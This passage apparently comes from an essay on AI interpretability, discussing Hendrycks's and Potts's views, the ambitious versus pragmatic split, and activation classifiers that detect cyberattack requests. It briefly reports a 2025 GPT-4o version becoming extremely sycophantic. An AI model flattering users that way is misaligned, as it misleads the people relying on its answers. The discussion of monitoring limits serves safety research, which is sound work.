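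Whether people must understand the theory depends on what they want from it. A theory too complicated for anyone to follow could still predict which features will form, and people could check the predictions by experiment. It would meet the six requirements above but fail the goal of being intuitive. Overseers could trust it only as far as they had tested it.

### Can a large model have a short explanation?

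In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that large models may have no explanation short enough for people to use. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of a billion. If that were possible, Hendrycks suggests, developers could probably have built a much simpler model instead.

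A shorter summary might cover most of what a model does, but it would leave out rare cases, where many risks arise. Hendrycks cites a 2023 study in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The components they found explained the task less well when its format changed slightly. Hendrycks would rather study AI as meteorologists study the weather, starting from large-scale patterns. One such approach, representation engineering, looks for meaning in the activity of many neurons together.

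The argument about length is stronger against a complete description of a model than against a theory of training. The program that trains a model is fairly short, and together with the data and the random starting weights it determines the terabytes of weights, apart from small hardware effects. A short law can likewise have consequences that take far more space to write down. But much of what a model stores comes from the data, and no law could shorten that part. A theory of training could not derive from general principles that the capital of Texas is Austin, although it might predict how many mentions of this fact a model needs to learn it.

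The point about rare cases is harder to answer. Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as favouring accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, but averages can hide what matters for safety. The gradient outer product failed badly in an example where one input in 100,000 had a large effect. A theory built on averages would therefore need extra results about rare inputs to support claims about dangerous behaviour.

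In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against several objections, including the view that the best models must be impossible to interpret. He argues that neural networks are deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. This argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers are held back by the networks' complexity, not by lack of access to them.

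Potts is more convincing on practical value. He gives examples of analysis leading to better models, such as new sequence model designs that followed from the discovery of induction heads. But he concedes that he has no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one used a circuit to find or explain the problem.

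Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working. He wants the field to do deeper theoretical work, so his position is closer to that of Simon and colleagues than his doubts about Cammarata's essay might suggest.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

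Interpretability researchers disagree about how much explanation they need. Simon and colleagues distinguish an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific account of how networks work, from a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and that it considers important for developing very capable AI safely, and it judges its progress by experiments.

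Pragmatic work can succeed without meeting any of the six requirements. For example, a company that wants to detect requests for help with a cyberattack can train a simple classifier on the model's activations and measure how many of these requests it catches. The classifier is useful if it works on new requests, even if nobody knows how many features it uses or why training produced them. If the company retrains the model, it can retrain the classifier too.

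That approach works because the company can collect examples of what it wants to detect. It helps much less when the company wants to know whether a model has a capability or tendency that no one has thought to test for. No collection of examples would be complete, and a classifier may find nothing because it was trained to detect something else. Showing that a model lacks any such capability or tendency requires either a demonstrably complete inventory of the finished network or a theory of training that rules it out.
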